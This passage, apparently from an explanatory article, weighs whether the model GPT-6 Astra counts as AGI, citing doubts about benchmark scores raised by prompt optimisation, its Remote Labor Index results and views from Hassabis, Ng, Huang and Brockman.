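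Independent researchers and the makers of some benchmarks doubt the evidence. According to Live Science, they warned that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation, which means refining a model's instructions until it does well on a test. If people have to do this separately for each test, a high score partly reflects their work and is weaker evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar problem. Outside evaluators also complained that opaque testing made it hard to tell how reliable Astra was.

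Hassabis has a similar objection to benchmarks. According to 程, he sees high scores on fixed tests of science questions, competition mathematics and software repair as optimisation for narrow tasks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng says he doesn't know when AGI will come but is sure that today's benchmarks can't detect it. Even Huang, who thinks AGI is here, said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia on their own.

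Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, but it falls short of two important ones. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On the Remote Labor Index, which includes no physical work, Astra matched or beat the professionals on only about 21% of projects. Astra also fails Hassabis's test. Craig supplied the strategy that Astra helped carry out, and specialists dispute whether the theory of gravity Astra helped Chandrasekaran develop is consistent.

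Brockman's view still has some merit. Astra can write software, prove theorems and help with particle theory, a range that would have sounded like AGI to many people a few years ago. If he is right about the date, physics did get an early result, because Craig published his lattice construction in October, about a month after Astra's release. But software had already changed by then, and call centre employment had been falling for more than two years.
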